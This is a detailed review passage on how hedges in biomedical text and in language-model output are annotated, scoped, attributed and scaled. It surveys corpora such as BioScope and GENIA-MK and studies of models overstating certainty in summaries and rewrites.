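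Some sentences have no single correct scope. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected" could mean that the disease is certainly mild and only its type is unknown, or that it is either mild and viral or else reactive. Context rarely shows which reading is correct. Vincze and colleagues chose the widest scope in such cases, so BioScope's labels tend to cover too much.

### How well people and programs find the scope

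The two linguists who annotated BioScope agreed less often on scope in full papers than in the other texts. The table gives their agreement on hedges as F-scores out of 100.

| | Radiology reports | Abstracts | Full papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the scope | 89.36 | 87.52 | 75.49 |
| End of the scope | 91.28 | 87.13 | 82.40 |
| Both | 81.90 | 76.72 | 62.50 |

Vincze and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scientific text partly to its longer sentences. The annotators' experience made a bigger difference for scopes than for cues. On full papers, the more experienced linguist scored 89.67 against the final scopes, and the other scored 66.72.

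These figures seem to cover only the cues that both linguists marked, since for negation in abstracts the full-scope score (92.46) is higher than the cue score (91.46). If so, their agreement on cue and scope together was lower. For hedges in full papers, it would be about 49 (the cue score of 77.6 multiplied by 62.5%).

That estimate makes the results of the CoNLL-2010 scope task look better. Thirteen teams entered, and the best F-score was 57.3, with a precision of 59.6 and a recall of 55.2. A program got credit for a scope only if it found the exact cue and both exact boundaries, so it got none if it included a citation that the annotators had left out. Farkas and colleagues call this measure "very strict" and question the demand for an exact cue, since most users care more about which text is uncertain than about which word makes it so.

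The winning team was only average at finding cues, with an F-score of 76.7, but it won because it got the exact scope for roughly three quarters of the cues it found. The runner-up on cues in the biology task scored 80.9 for cues but only 44.7 for scopes, so a system could be good at finding hedges and still often miss what they cover.

Scores have risen a lot since 2010, partly because the test became easier and partly because the programs improved. In *Neural Token Representations and Negation and Speculation Scope Detection* (2019), Sergeeva, Tahmasebi and colleagues gave their program the correct cue, so it only had to find the scope. A version of BERT exactly matched 89.3% of hedge scopes in BioScope's abstracts and 83.7% in its radiology reports.

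Other researchers also supply the cue but score each word separately. Britto and Khandelwal (2020) used this method in *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures* and reached F-scores of 97.9 on abstracts and 96.9 on full papers. The highest published score for hedge scope in the abstracts seems to be the 98.4 that Tiwary, Madhubalan and Gautam (2022) reported in *No means ‘No’*.

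Word-by-word scores can hide serious mistakes. If the correct scope has 20 words and a program marks only the first 17, leaving out "and gene H", its F-score for that sentence is 0.92, even though it has turned an uncertain claim about gene H into a fact. Exact matching would give it 0, which is about right for this mistake but too harsh for a missing comma.

Punctuation also makes many scopes easy to find. In *Detecting negation scope is easy, except when it isn't*, Fancellu, Lopez and colleagues (2017) tested a rule that marks everything from a negation cue to the nearest punctuation mark or the end of the sentence. The rule found 64.6% of negation scopes exactly in BioScope's abstracts and 50.4% in its full papers. Their neural network found 81.4% and 54.5%. In the full-paper development set, the network correctly found 84% of scopes whose boundaries were marked by punctuation and 30%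 of the others.

BERT later narrowed this gap. Sergeeva and colleagues found that, in abstracts, it matched 87.0% of all negation scopes and 82.5% of those not marked off by punctuation. Both results concern negation, but hedge scopes follow many of the same grammatical rules.

High scores on BioScope also carry over poorly to other kinds of text. When Britto and Khandelwal trained their networks on product reviews and tested them on biology, word-by-word scores for hedge scope fell to between 76 and 83. The radiology study *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* found two existing tools, NegBio and NegBERT, unsuitable for new reports without further training. Scopes are also hard to detect in speech. In *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of survey interviews held through virtual-reality avatars, negation scopes averaged 5.1 tokens (roughly words), but the study's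 own model predicted scopes averaging 3.6. The model most often erred by starting a scope too late or ending it too early. The same error with a hedge would present part of a doubtful claim as certain.

When language models work from a few examples, their scores also depend on how they have to write the answer. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ten worked examples and no instructions, and had it find the scope of a marked negation in a sentence from a product review.

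| Form of the answer | Correct scopes |
| --- | --- |
| Copy out the words in the scope | 76.0% |
| Repeat the sentence with brackets around the scope | 69.8% |
| Give only the last word of the scope | 32.6% |
| Write 1 for each token in the scope and 0 for each of the others | 0.0% |

A simple baseline scored about 56% on the first task. The score of zero is weak evidence about whether the model understood negation, since one miscounted token makes the whole string of digits wrong. Qwen3-4B is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Still, the spread in scores is a good reason to have a judge model copy out the text a hedge covers instead of giving its position.

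### Two ways to mark the same doubt

Even a perfect scope detector would reproduce the choices of the people who labelled its training data. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2011) showed how much those choices matter in *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*, which compares BioScope with the Genia Event corpus on the 8,942 sentences, from 958 abstracts, that appear in both.

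Genia's annotators listed the biological events in each sentence, such as one protein activating another, instead of marking cues or scopes. They labelled each event separately as certain, probable or doubtful, and as existing or not. The word for an event can be a verb, a noun such as "transcription" or an adjective such as "inducible".

In one sentence that shows the difference, researchers write that their data "suggest" that changes in AP-1, a protein complex that controls genes, are a key mechanism for increasing the transcription of IL-2, the first step in making that immune protein. They add that the changes "may underlie" costimulation, a second signal that helps activate immune cells. In BioScope, the scope of "suggest" runs to the end of the sentence and covers all six events that Genia's annotators found.

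| Event | Labelled probable in Genia Event? |
| --- | --- |
| The composition of AP-1 changes. | no |
| The changes are a key mechanism. | yes |
| Transcription of IL-2 increases. | no |
| IL-2 is transcribed. | no |
| The changes underlie costimulation. | yes |
| Costimulation takes place. | no |

The writers accept that cells transcribe IL-2 and are proposing an explanation for it. Genia's labels capture this, but someone who applied BioScope's scope to every event would mark four accepted facts as doubtful. In the comparison, this sentence counts as two agreements and four disagreements.

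The reported agreement rate across all the shared sentences is 48%. This is consistent with an F-score, which is 48.7% when calculated from the published counts for hedging and negation together. The two corpora agree in 32% of these cases, and in 25% of cases for hedging alone.

Most of the disagreement is over events that fall inside BioScope's hedge scopes but that Genia's annotators did not label probable. Of the 1,475 events they did label probable, 1,295 (88%) were at least partly inside a BioScope hedge scope. But only 26% of the 5,056 events at least partly inside such a scope were labelled probable. A BioScope scope therefore usually contains the doubtful event along with several others that are not in doubt. The counts exaggerate this somewhat, because they include events with only one part inside the scope.

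To find the causes, Vincze and colleagues examined 200 sentences by hand, half with hedging mismatches and half with negation mismatches.

| Cause of the mismatch | Marked only in BioScope | Marked only in Genia Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event inside a larger event | 68% | none |
| Different views of what a word means | 20% | 72% |
| Grammar, such as the treatment of subjects | 7% | 3% |
| Negative prefixes, as in "independent" | none | 14% |
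| Annotation errors | 5% | 11% |

The AP-1 sentence is an example of the first cause, which accounts for about 60% of all mismatches. Many of the differences over meaning involve words for ability. Genia's annotators labelled an event as probable if a protein had "the ability" to cause it, but BioScope's saw no hedge there. Genia's annotators also treated claims that people "traditionally" hold as probable. BioScope's did not, because such wording hides whose opinion it is without making the claim itself uncertain.

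The comparison left out Genia's "doubtful" label, which covers events that researchers are only investigating, as in "We then investigated if". Only 17% of the words marking such events fell inside a BioScope hedge scope, so including these events would probably have lowered the agreement further.

The two corpora suit different uses. Vincze and colleagues argue that a biologist looking for new knowledge mostly wants a sentence's main claim, and that BioScope's cues can help a program decide whether that claim is hedged. They recommend following the grammar from the cue to the main verb instead of applying the hedge to everything in its scope. Someone building a database of individual events needs Genia's finer labels, because hedging everything in the scope would make well-established facts look uncertain.

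### How evaluations split a model's answer

Researchers who score hedges in a model's answer face the same choice between scoring whole sentences and scoring individual claims. In Liu and Cohan's study of short answers, the models wrote at most one hedge per sentence, so the choice mattered less. But longer answers mix firm and doubtful claims in one sentence.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to list the assertions in an answer and then score how confident each one sounds. Its example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", contains two assertions, and "possibly" applies only to the year of birth. If the judge scored the whole sentence at once, the model would also seem unsure that Obama is a politician, and its answer would seem less faithful than it is.

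Explanations are harder to split into hedged and unhedged claims. The invented answer "The drug lowers blood pressure, probably because it relaxes the artery walls" states the fall in blood pressure as a fact and hedges the explanation. The wording does not settle whether the drug relaxes the artery walls at all. A doctor could be sure that it does and still doubt that this is why blood pressure falls. As in the AP-1 sentence, the hedge certainly covers the link between two events, but not necessarily the events themselves.

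Some splitting methods remove that link. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for breaking text into checkable claims, has a rule that splits "A because B" into two claims, A and B. Here, the claims would be "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The drug relaxes the artery walls". This removes the explanation, which is the only claim the hedge clearly covers. The splitter then has to drop "probably" or attach it to a claim that the original answer may not have hedged.

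Another rule in the same prompt requires the splitter to keep the original modality or reporting verb. *CREDENCE* describes a check for this that uses a list of 27 expressions, including "suggested" and "indicated". The list contains only reporting verbs, so the check can detect a lost "suggested" but not a lost "probably". It also matches only the listed forms of each verb.

*TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking method, protects negation more directly, and hedges need the same protection. Its prompt requires the splitter to keep words such as "not" inside the relation between two things and never move them into a separate qualifier. Otherwise, "Protein P does not activate gene G" could become "Protein P activates gene G" with "not" stored beside it, and a later step that ignored the qualifier would reverse the claim.

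Tests of how well a system splits text into claims can miss a lost hedge. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures correctness separately from completeness, which estimates whether the split claims together support the original text. A firm claim logically supports a weaker one, so if a splitter turns "Protein P may activate gene G" into "Protein P activates gene G", the new claim still supports the original and the completeness score need not fall. Checking whether the original supports the new claim would expose the error, because "may activate" does not support "activates".

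Researchers have also not agreed on how large a claim should be. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of an "atomic" claim contentious and proposes "an indivisible minimal fact" about one thing or the relation between several. Its criteria include that a claim must keep enough information to be consistent with the original, and a claim that has lost its hedge would fail this test.

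The number of claims varies widely between methods. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. A sentence saying that an athlete was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986 could be treated as one claim, or split into three about the medal, the event and the year. If the sentence said she was "possibly" a medallist, a method that kept it whole would produce one hedged claim. A method that split it might copy "possibly" into all three claims, or keep it only in the claim about the medal. An average over claims would then depend partly on the splitting method, even for the same answer.

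No published evaluation of long answers seems to report how often its splitter attaches a hedge to the wrong claim. Liu and colleagues describe two comparisons with human ratings, one on 300 short answers and one on 800 texts of various lengths. Both test how well the judge rates the confidence of a given text, not whether it assigned each hedge to the right claim. To measure that, people would have to mark which claims each hedge covers in a sample of answers. The work on BioScope suggests that at least two people should do this independently, since even trained linguists often disagreed about scope in full papers.

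## Whose uncertainty a hedge reports

Even when it is clear which claim a hedge covers, the doubt may belong to someone other than the writer. In the invented sentence "The referring doctor suspects pneumonia, but the lungs are clear", the word "suspects" hedges the claim that the patient has pneumonia, and the doubt is the referring doctor's. The radiologist who wrote the sentence is fairly sure that there is no pneumonia. A program that took "suspects" for the radiologist's own view would wrongly report that the radiologist thinks pneumonia is likely.

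### Kinds of hedge

Szarvas and colleagues sorted the hedges in biomedical papers, news reports and Wikipedia articles into four kinds. The table gives their example of each kind and that kind's share of the hedge cues in BioScope (plus the 15 test articles from CoNLL-2010) and in FactBank, a news corpus.

| Kind | Example | BioScope | FactBank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | "It may be raining." | 69% | 42% |
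| Belief | "He believes that the Earth is flat." | 8% | 28% |
| Investigation | "We examined the role of NF-kappa B in protein activation." | 19% | 5% |
| Condition | "If it rains, we'll stay in." | 4% | 25% |

Only epistemic hedges reliably express the writer's own doubt, and almost a third of the cues in BioScope are of other kinds. A writer can use a belief hedge to report an opinion they know to be wrong, as when they write that a man believes the Earth is flat.

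The labels depend mainly on the cue word, so "think" and "believe" count as belief cues whoever holds the belief. "I believe the juice affects this drug" and "Some pharmacists believe the juice affects this drug" would get the same label, although only the first expresses the speaker's own view. This is awkward for research on language models, because "I think" and "I believe" are among the plainest ways for a model to express its own doubt.

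Szarvas and colleagues treat vagueness, such as that of Wikipedia's weasel words, separately. "It is widely thought that the juice affects this drug" doesn't identify who holds the opinion, so the reader cannot judge how good it is or whether the writer shares it. In scientific papers, references often supply the missing source. One example from Szarvas and colleagues opens with "It is currently believed" and ends with four citations, which a reader can look up. News writers usually name the source in the sentence itself. When a model writes "it is widely thought" without a name or a reference, the reader has no way to check.

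### Where a claim comes from

Thompson, Nawaz and colleagues (2011), in *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation*, recorded the source of a claim separately from its certainty. They created the GENIA-MK corpus by labelling, on five dimensions, each of the 36,858 biological events already marked in the 1,000 abstracts of the Genia Event corpus. The examples below adapt theirs to an invented protein, P, and the kappa values come from 104 abstracts that a biologist and a linguist both labelled.

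| Dimension | Example | Label | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge type | We examined whether protein P activates gene G. | investigation | 0.84 |
| Certainty level | Protein P might activate gene G. | low | 0.86 |
| Polarity | Protein P did not activate gene G. | negative | 0.93 |
| Manner | Protein P partially activated gene G. | low | 0.86 |
| Source | Previous studies have shown that protein P activates gene G. | other study | 0.88 |

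The manner dimension separates a weak effect from a weak belief. Saying that a protein "partially activated" a gene expresses no doubt that the protein acts on the gene. The original Genia annotators had no label for weak effects, and one of them marked a protein's "less important role" in a process as if the phrase meant the protein had no role. A scorer could make a similar mistake with a model's answer by counting "slightly" in "slightly raises blood pressure" as a hedge.

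Knowledge type has six values, three of which matter most for hedging. An observation is something the researchers saw, such as "Protein P activated gene G in the treated cells". An analysis is an inference, as in "These results indicate that protein P activates gene G". A fact is established knowledge, as in "Protein P is known to activate gene G". Observations made up 35% of all events, analyses 18% and facts 8%. Thompson and colleagues treated certainty as relevant only to analyses, and authors hedged almost half of them.

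Every analysis had a cue word, but only 7% of observations and 5% of facts did. Without a cue, readers rely on tense and context. Past tense usually signals an observation and present tense a fact, but authors also report observations in the present tense. Confusing the two was one of the largest sources of disagreement between annotators, and some cases seemed to need a biologist's knowledge to tell apart.

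The source dimension records whether a claim comes from the current study or an earlier one. An event counted as part of the current study unless a cue marked it as earlier work. The annotators attributed only 545 events, or 1.5%, to earlier work, mostly because of cues such as "previously" and "recent studies". Thompson and colleagues expected a much larger share in full papers, since abstracts mainly summarise new work and may often lack citations.

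That default does not suit a language model. A model answering a medical question has usually run no study, so nearly everything it says comes from other people's work, whether or not it mentions them. Anyone labeling model output with this scheme would have to reverse the default and identify which statements concern the model itself.

Programs can learn these labels to some extent. In *Extracting semantically enriched events from biomedical literature*, Miwa, Thompson and colleagues (2012) trained a system on GENIA-MK to find events and label them on all five dimensions. On a related corpus, its F-score for each dimension, averaged over that dimension's values, ranged from 57% to 87%.

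### Counting only the writer's present doubt

Bongelli, Riccioni and colleagues (2019), in *Writers’ uncertainty in scientific and popular biomedical articles*, counted only hedges that expressed the writer's own doubt at the time of writing. They would exclude "Doctor Adler supposes that there is a relationship between smoking and lung cancer" because the doubt is Adler's. They would also exclude "It seemed to me that there was a relationship" because the writer is reporting a past doubt and may since have settled it.

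They applied this rule to 12 research articles from the *British Medical Journal* and 12 popular articles from *Discover* magazine, all published in 2013, and measured the share of words inside the scope of a hedge. Judges agreed closely on the markers, with a kappa of 0.93 for the journal and 0.89 for the magazine.

| | *British Medical Journal* | *Discover* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 55,198 | 36,559 |
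| Share of words in uncertain passages | 9% | 12% |
| Range across single articles | 4% to 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Markers that are modal verbs, such as "may" or "could" | 57% | 60% |
| Direct questions that express doubt | 1 | 25 |

Popular writing therefore contained slightly more of the writers' own doubt. Bongelli and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but their test treated words as independent, and a single hedge can make a dozen words count as uncertain. With 12 articles on each side and such wide ranges, a different sample could well have narrowed or reversed the gap.

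Bongelli and colleagues found a larger change in their older material. In *British Medical Journal* articles from before 2008 that used the modern structure of introduction, methods, results and discussion, 18% of the text was uncertain, twice the share in 2013. They suggest several possible causes, including better technology, peer review and the journal's rising prestige.

The writers rarely mentioned themselves when they hedged. Among the journal's 361 markers, "we think" appeared twice, while "suggest" and "suggests" appeared 19 times. Bongelli and colleagues counted "these results suggest" as the writer's own doubt, which makes sense for a research article because the writers ran the study and are unsure because its evidence is weak. A model summarising somebody else's study can be unsure for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

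In *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) labelled other people's doubts instead of discarding them. In 975 sentences from 312 articles, their annotators recorded whether each expression of uncertainty belonged to the article's authors or to an earlier study. Ningrum and colleagues point out that scientists cite doubts from earlier work to persuade readers or to describe the state of knowledge, so deleting those doubts would lose information about the field.

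### What "studies suggest" can mean in a model's answer

Suppose a model writes, "Studies suggest that grapefruit juice affects this drug." The hedge could have at least three explanations, and the reader should respond differently to each.

| Explanation | How the model would answer further questions | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence is weak. | It consistently describes a few small studies that point to an effect. | Treat the effect as unsettled. |
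| The model is unsure what it has learned. | It sometimes says there is an effect and sometimes denies it. | Look the answer up. |
| The model is copying scientific style. | It consistently says that the effect is well established. | Ignore the hedge. |

A scorer that treats every hedge as the model's own doubt will misjudge answers about weak evidence. Suppose the scorer converts "suggest" to a stated confidence of 0.65, then samples 20 more answers. All 20 say that studies suggest an effect, so the scorer counts them as agreeing with the original and assigns an internal confidence of 1. The gap of 0.35 makes the answer look underconfident. But the model described the state of the evidence consistently and without doubt. If the scorer instead assesses the claim "some evidence points to an effect", stated and internal confidence are both close to 1 and the gap disappears.

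The opposite mistake, presenting the model's own uncertainty as the field's, is harder to notice. If the model is unsure of its memory, its internal confidence that the juice affects the drug might be 0.65. "Studies suggest" would then get a perfect score, although the model may have no particular studies to cite. The reader would conclude that medicine has not settled the question, when a pharmacist could have answered it quickly. "I think it does, but I'm not sure I remember correctly" would express the same amount of doubt and give the right reason for it.

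Evaluations of models mostly put all these expressions on one scale. Liu and Cohan's prompt for extracting hedges lists "to the best of my recollection", which concerns the model's memory, alongside "based on the available information" and "all signs point to", which concern the evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of sentences from 0 to 100. They gave an average of 70 to "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586" and 55 to a sentence that began "If I recall correctly". The ratings measure how sure each sentence sounds but not what the speaker is unsure about.

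Readers may not make the distinction either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after reading different hedges. They did so 4% of the time after both "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", even though the second implies that nobody could know. Both hedges contain "maybe", which may have been enough to discourage reliance. First-person phrases dominate the paper's list of the expressions of doubt that chat models of the time produced most often, with "I'm not sure" appearing 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times.

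No published evaluation seems to sort the hedges in model output by these three explanations. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), a review of computational work on hedging, notes that earlier studies do not distinguish "performed hesitancy" from genuine marking of uncertainty. Wording alone cannot show which of the three explanations applies, because the sentence about grapefruit juice is identical in all three cases. A researcher would have to ask the model separately whether the claim is true and how strong the evidence is, then see which answers stay the same.

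### Whether summaries keep the limits of the original

Summaries are easier to test, because the original text fixes how cautious the summary should be. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the originals: 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. They looked at how broadly each text stated its results and counted a conclusion as "generalized" if it did at least one of three things:

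- It described a whole category without a number or quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It stated a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

One original abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The model dropped the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety.

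The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models tested. Every model in the table except Claude generalized more often when asked. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

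Their best-known comparison is between the models' summaries of the 100 full articles and summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The experts were writing for other experts, so the result may not hold for press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

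These numbers measure how broad the claims are, not whether hedges were lost. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often contained words such as "suggests" and "may". In one example, the original stated that patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days of a hip or knee operation than patients on enoxaparin. LLaMA summarized this as "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. The summary added a hedge but dropped the 90-day limit, so a program that counted hedges would rate it as more cautious than the original even though its claim is broader.

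It is also debatable whether the change of tense distorts the claim. Turning "was associated" into "is associated" moves it from what GENIA-MK calls an observation towards a fact, and even trained annotators had trouble telling those apart. Some readers will see a broader claim and others only a change of style. A follow-up paper, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. The dropped doses and time limits are stronger evidence of distortion than the changes to the verbs.

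### Certainty in rewrites by newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated this work on newer models. The closest test measures certainty instead of breadth. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

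To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale interpreted like kappa). The judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a person. But the low agreement means many of the differences are slight or open to interpretation, and the results below count slight differences too.

The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies. One task was to rewrite a finding as if for *The New York Times*, and the other was to paraphrase a sentence from an X-ray report.

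| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray: more certain | X-ray: less certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that most models raise certainty more often than they lower it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. This matches most of their results, but in news writing GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. In paraphrases of X-ray reports, where a lost hedge could affect treatment, all three models leaned towards more certainty. One smaller model turned a report that listed lung disease as a possible explanation into one that named it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase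 and 40% after five successive paraphrases.

The news task encourages confident writing, so some of the change may come from the genre. When the judge compared the same findings with news stories by human writers, it detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models in the main test. This comparison is rough because the journalists had different aims and more context.

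Belem and colleagues also tested whole texts, which is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee did. In summaries and other rewrites of 500 academic abstracts, five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less secure than those for single sentences because people have not yet checked the method that matches claims in each abstract to claims in its rewrite.

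Some remedies had different effects in the two studies. Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve certainty, along with two more general instructions, lowered the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty also roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but many sentences still changed. Removing randomness from the output, which had helped in the earlier study, increased distortion by 9% to 20%. A model can keep a claim narrow while making it sound more certain, so the results do not contradict each other.

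Newer models can do well when the task is more specific. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on questions about papers linking microbes to cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 2 and GPT-5 Nano in 7. A model with a true error rate of up to about 4% could still make no such errors in 75 answers. The models also omitted information, and a missing qualifier can leave a claim too strong even if the rest is accurate.

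Published papers may already contain fewer hedges because of language models. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of ten common hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after such models became available, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. This is consistent with models removing hedges when researchers use them to edit, but the decline in hedging in the *British Medical Journal* happened before these models existed, so other causes can produce the same pattern.

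Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims in which they have high confidence and weaken those in which they have low confidence. They asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1). Stated support is an imperfect measure of a model's internal confidence, but the result suggests that a hedge lost or added in rewriting reveals little about that confidence. Belem and colleagues think the changes may come from habits learned from each genre or from later training that rewards decisive answers, but their experiments do not establish either cause.

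## How strong a hedge is

To compare a hedge with a model's internal confidence, researchers need to know how much doubt the hedge expresses. Most readers can tell that "may" is weaker than "probably", but placing hedges on a scale is harder, and one of the first attempts to do so with biomedical text failed.

### High and low speculation

Light and colleagues, who also tested the list of 14 strings for finding hedges, asked annotators to sort sentences into three groups. A "definite" sentence contained no speculation. In a "low speculative" sentence, the claim followed almost directly from the results, with "a small leap of faith". In a "high speculative" sentence, the leap was more dramatic. The team left rules about particular words out of the guidelines because it wanted to know whether people could apply the general idea.

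Light and Vladimir Leontiev, a research scientist in anatomy and cell biology, labelled the same 63 abstracts on gene regulation. The table compares their labels for 531 sentences.

| | Leontiev: high | Leontiev: low | Leontiev: definite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light: high | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Light: low | 10 | 26 | 19 |
| Light: definite | 3 | 12 | 440 |

Two annotators mostly agreed on which sentences were speculative, with a kappa of 0.68. Another pair reached 0.63 on the last two sentences of each of 100 abstracts about Crohn's disease.

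The two annotators agreed barely more often than chance on how speculative the gene regulation sentences were. Both called 52 of the sentences speculative, and they gave 31 of those the same level, high or low. Because each annotator labelled most of the 52 as low, chance alone would produce about 30 matches, so the kappa was only 0.03. On the Crohn's disease abstracts, they agreed that 14 sentences were speculative and both labelled all 14 as low, so a kappa for strength could not be calculated.

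With only 52 sentences, the margin of error is roughly 0.3, so the true kappa could be as high as 0.35, which would still be poor agreement. Light and colleagues described their kappas as trends at best and planned to drop the distinction between high and low.

The paper's own examples suggest why the distinction between more and less speculative sentences was so hard to apply. One of the more speculative sentences says that a compound binds to a protein "probably" at certain cavities. One of the less speculative sentences says that results "suggest" that a mechanism "may be" at work. Going by the words alone, most readers would put these the other way round. The annotators had to judge how far each claim went beyond the evidence, which requires knowing the field as well as reading the hedge.

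### The certainty levels of GENIA-MK

Thompson and colleagues had more success with the certainty dimension of their GENIA-MK corpus. They numbered the levels instead of using names such as "probable" and "possible", so that annotators would not tie a level to one word.

| Level | Meaning | Typical cues | Share of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L3 | No sign of doubt, or that the event happens only some of the time | none | 91.9% |
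| L2 | High but incomplete confidence, or the event happens often | "likely", "suggest", "often" | 6.0% |
| L1 | Low confidence, or the event happens only sometimes or rarely | "may", "perhaps", "sometimes" | 2.1% |

However, comparing the two annotators' kappa of 0.86 for these levels with Light's 0.03 exaggerates the difference, because the 0.86 covers all three levels, including the large group of events with no hedge. Light's kappa for all three of his labels was 0.53.

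A three-level kappa can be high even if annotators disagree about strength. If two annotators agreed perfectly on which events are hedged but chose between L1 and L2 at random, in the proportions found in the corpus, their kappa would still be about 0.80. Most of the 0.86 could therefore come from agreement on whether a hedge was present.

The annotators must have agreed on strength to some extent, though. If the abstracts they both labelled had the same mix of levels as the whole corpus, their kappa for L1 against L2 was at least about 0.33. That minimum assumes every disagreement was between those two levels, and kappa was higher if some were about whether an event was hedged at all.

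Several differences in method could explain the better result. Thompson and colleagues wrote 66 pages of guidelines with lists of cues, and added new cues as annotators reported them. Their annotators also practised on 70 abstracts and received detailed feedback every week. Light's annotators discussed general issues beforehand but none of the specific examples they would label.

The limited vocabulary also made it easier for annotators to agree. "May" alone made up 67% of the L1 cues, and L1 had only 23 different cues. An annotator who learned to label "may" as L1 and "suggest" as L2 would get many of the hedged events right. The high kappa therefore shows that trained people can apply a convention consistently, but it is weaker evidence that untrained readers would find "may" more doubtful than "suggest".

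A later corpus, *SNPPhenA* (Bokharaeian, Diaz and colleagues, 2017), fits the same explanation. It labels how confidently abstracts link genetic variants to traits such as obesity. Its annotators also had written rules for choosing a confidence level, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

GENIA-MK's levels have a drawback for research on language models because they combine doubt with frequency. The most common L2 cue, "can", usually expresses an ability. "This drug sometimes causes headaches" would be L1, although a writer could be certain of it. Similarly, "one patient in ten gets a headache" is a claim about patients, and a model's confidence in it could be close to 1.

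### What people take the words to mean

Another way to measure a hedge is to ask people what probability it expresses. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 such studies. Different groups of people broadly agreed on most of the 52 expressions. The main exception was "possible", which some respondents placed near 0% and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% describes neither group well.

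The same word can also mean different things in different contexts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. It also cites an experiment in which people assigned the same phrase a higher probability when it described a common event than a rare one. A patient might therefore think a "likely" headache is more probable than "likely" liver failure.

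"Likely" and "unlikely" are not exact opposites. If they were, their average values would add up to 100%, but in the human data they add up to 85%. If "likely" means 70%, for example, "unlikely" means 15%. A scorer measuring confidence in the outcome each sentence favors would then give "the juice is unlikely to affect this drug" 0.85 for no effect, but "the juice is likely to affect this drug" only 0.70 for an effect.

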